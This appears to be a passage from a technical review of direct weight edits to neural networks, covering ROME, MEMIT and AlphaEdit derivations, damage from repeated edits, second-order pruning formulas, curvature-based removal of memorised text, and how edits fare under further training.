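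λΔC₀ + (W₀ + Δ)K₁K₁ᵀ − M₁K₁ᵀ = 0,

and therefore

Δ = (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ(λC₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This is the MEMIT formula with the scaling of C₀ written out. ROME's formula follows from the same goal if the new pair must fit exactly.

The PBRF and K-FADE also avoid needing a minimum by comparing a model with its own earlier outputs. This works even better for direct edits, because a layer's output is exactly linear in W and the objective is exactly quadratic. C₀ cannot have negative eigenvalues, and it is invertible if enough of the old keys are linearly independent. GPT-2 XL needs 6,400, and Gupta and colleagues say editors use far more in practice.

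The two goals lead to different edits if training is unfinished. In the two-weight example, suppose the old values were 4 for the common key and 0 for the rare one, but training stopped at W = (3, 0).

| Edit | Common key (1, 0) | Rare key (0, 1) | New key (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ROME formula | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Best fit to the old values | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10 |
| Change only the rarely used weight | 3 | 7 | 10 |

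The best fit to the old values combines the edit with the rest of the training and moves the common output by 1.6. ROME moves it by only 0.7, which is better if the goal is to change the model as little as possible. A residual gradient therefore does not invalidate a ROME or MEMIT edit, although the edit leaves the training unfinished.

The last row illustrates the idea behind *AlphaEdit* (2024), which restricts the edit to the null space of the old keys, so that ΔK₀ = 0. This leaves the old outputs unchanged, so the method does not need a minimum either. But if the old keys are varied enough to make C₀ invertible, the only such edit is zero, so a practical version must also allow changes in directions where the old keys have only small components. In the example, this keeps the common key's output the same but moves the rare key's output from 0 to 7.

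These derivations protect only one layer's outputs on a sample of keys, so none of them guarantees that the whole model will behave well. A key outside the sample may give a very different output after the edit.

### Damage from repeated edits

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by inserting 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When they applied ROME to the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer 21.0 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 per cent.

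Repeated edits also caused problems for MEMIT. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-J received a sequence of edits drawn from 2,000 counterfactual statements. Answers about related subjects got steadily worse as the edits accumulated. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, perhaps because MEMIT spreads each fact over several layers.

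In the two-weight example, suppose a second edit with the same C follows the ROME edit and raises the output for the key (−1, 1) by 5. It also raises the output for (1, 1) by 4, from the 10 set by the first edit to 14. This interference depends only on the two keys and C, not on the starting weights. Adding the first edit's key to C would reduce it.

*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) links ROME's collapse to its requirement that each new fact fit exactly, and says the effects of successive edits probably compound. Gupta and colleagues tested whether exact fitting is the problem. They derived EMMET, a version of ROME that inserts many facts at once and fits them all exactly, apart from a small correction for numerical stability. With up to 10,000 facts, EMMET performed almost identically to MEMIT. After batches of 256 edits to Llama 2,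 both methods also reduced performance on four language tasks by similar amounts. Exact fitting therefore doesn't seem harmful in itself.

Gupta and colleagues used r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, in their comparisons and report that it does not cause collapse. Both versions edit the same models, so unfinished pretraining cannot explain why only one of them causes collapse.

### Pruning and the missing gradient

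Pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller, is an older kind of direct edit, and its formulas do use the curvature of the training loss. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to delete the weights whose removal would raise the loss least. They started with the local map of the loss and dropped the gradient term because they assumed that training had converged to a minimum. They also ignored interactions between weights. Setting a weight w to zero then raises the loss by about

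½hw²,

where h is the curvature for that weight.

"Optimal Brain Damage" tested this on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten postcodes. The predicted rise in the loss matched the actual rise for up to about 800 deleted weights. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 weights with almost no drop in performance.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions between weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. For weight q, the predicted rise in the loss is

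w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian for that weight. This derivation also starts at a local minimum. On one benchmark, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced a network from 58 weights to 14 and kept its accuracy at 100 per cent.

Hassibi and Stork used the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the full Hessian. They justified this by imagining new target outputs that would keep the network near its current state, which is close to the idea behind the PBRF. But they did not use this idea to justify dropping the gradient.

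Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, restored the gradient in a variant called WoodTaylor. Let g be the gradient where training stopped. Their formula for choosing weights simplifies to

(w_q − [H⁻¹g]_q)² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

The Newton step that would finish training moves the weights by −H⁻¹g, so weight q would become w_q − [H⁻¹g]_q. WoodTaylor therefore evaluates each weight by its predicted value at the end of training instead of its current value.

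Including the gradient can change which weight to delete. Suppose the loss is ½(a − 2)² + ½(b − 1)² and training stopped at a = 0.5, b = 1. Without the gradient, the scores are 0.125 for a and 0.5 for b, so the formula deletes a. With the gradient, they are 2 and 0.5, so it deletes b. Deleting b is better even without further training, since it raises the loss by 0.5, while deleting a raises it by 0.875. As a weight w gets smaller, the slope term shrinks in proportion to w and the curvature term in proportion to w², so the gradient matters most for small weights, which are also the most likely to be pruned.

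Singh and Alistarh tested WoodTaylor on a small MNIST network trained for only two epochs. After losing up to about 90 per cent of its weights, the network was about 5 per cent more accurate than before pruning. The improvement probably comes at least partly from the Newton step, which continues training the network as well as pruning it. Applying that step without deleting any weights would show how much of the improvement comes from it. Singh and Alistarh also report that WoodTaylor can outperform WoodFisher, their version without the gradient, on a pretrained ResNet-20.

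Leaving out the gradient doesn't always cause serious problems. WoodFisher's quadratic approximation of the loss accurately predicted the loss after pruning for three layers of a pretrained ResNet-20. On ImageNet, gradual pruning with retraining removed 90 per cent of a ResNet-50's weights and lowered its accuracy only from 77.0 to 75.2 per cent. Retraining can compensate for poor deletions, so this result doesn't show that the formula identified the best weights to remove.

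### Removing memorised text by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that deletes directions in a weight matrix instead of single weights. The loss on a memorised example usually has high curvature in some direction specific to that example. These directions look flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts, whereas directions that many texts share keep a high curvature. The edit keeps the directions with high average curvature and deletes the rest.

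They estimate this curvature with K-FAC, using about 20 million tokens of text. One matrix, A, summarises the inputs to a layer's weights W, and another, G, summarises the gradients at its outputs. An eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A together define a direction in W, whose estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. The method writes W as a sum of these directions and keeps those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total. For the language model OLMo-2 7B, they set the share to 60 per cent and edited two matrices in each of three late layers.

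The table shows how often the edited model still reproduced memorised passages exactly. BalancedSubnet is an unlearning method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. The last row uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks directions by their size in W and needs no data. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Edit | Training text recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
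|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit suppressed quotations far better than BalancedSubnet, which had trained only on examples from the other set. But the SVD edit did almost as well without measuring curvature. The gap between these two edits was larger in the model with 1 billion weights, which still recited 27.7 per cent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6 per cent after the SVD edit.

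The edit also helped in an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5 per cent of these images, down from 81.6 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, compared with 67.8 after the SVD edit.

In the larger language model, the edit also damaged some useful abilities. The edited model scored 95 to 106 per cent of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86 per cent on recalling facts without a source text and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. In one word problem, it followed the same steps as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell most for rare kinds of facts, and accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent.

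The calculation does not require the model to be at a minimum of its loss. K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, so negative curvature is not a problem. Near-zero curvature is not a problem either, because the method never inverts that matrix.

Unfinished training could still affect how much harm the edit does. If δ is the change that deletes a direction, the loss changes by about gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. In a flat direction, the curvature term is small, but the slope term disappears only if the gradient along that direction is zero. If pretraining follows the river valley that Wen describes, the slope that remains after the learning rate has fallen is mainly along the river, where the loss is flat. The edit might then delete directions in which the model was still learning. No study has tested this, but researchers could do so by comparing gᵀδ with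 the measured rise in the loss.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that memorised text may return after further training. They needed labelled examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit, although the edit itself does not use them.

### Longer training can make a model more fragile

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to later changes, an effect it calls progressive sensitivity. Training for longer may therefore not fix any editing errors caused by a residual gradient. The paper finds that extra pretraining can worsen performance after a model learns to follow instructions or process images, and it proves that the effect occurs in a simplified linear model.

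Curvature may help explain this. A small random change in the weights is as likely to move down the loss slope as up it, so the gradient's effect averages to zero and the expected change in the loss depends on the curvature. A model could therefore become more fragile even as its gradient shrinks. If factual edits behave like other weight changes, they may damage a model more easily after longer training, even though the model becomes easier to describe with a formula. This is an inference, and no study seems to have tested it by applying the same ROME or MEMIT edits at successive pretraining checkpoints.

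### Do factual edits survive further training?

An edit can move a model away from a minimum. In the two-weight example, suppose training had finished at (4, 0), the best fit to the old values. The ROME edit would move the weights to (4.6, 5.4), where the loss on the old pairs has a nonzero gradient. Further training on those pairs alone would bring the weights back to (4, 0), and the output for the new fact would fall from 10 to 4. How long an edit lasts therefore depends on what the model is trained on next, even if the original training reached a minimum.

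*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited facts in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, then fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions. Fine-tuning generally weakened the edits, though the amount depended on the model, the editing method and the type of fine-tuning. AlphaEdit's edits faded more than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit protects old facts by storing its changes in a null space, but this may also make the changes easier to lose. The paper suggests that this space is especially sensitive to fine-tuning, which can overwrite the changes without penalty.

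In one exception, full fine-tuning after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL raised the edits' success rate by 3.37 percentage points, although the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with the edited facts. Some failed edits may have left the new answer only slightly less likely than the old one, so a small unrelated change was enough to reverse the order. One could test whether unfinished pretraining contributes to such changes by making the same edits at several pretraining checkpoints and fine-tuning edited and unedited copies on the same data.
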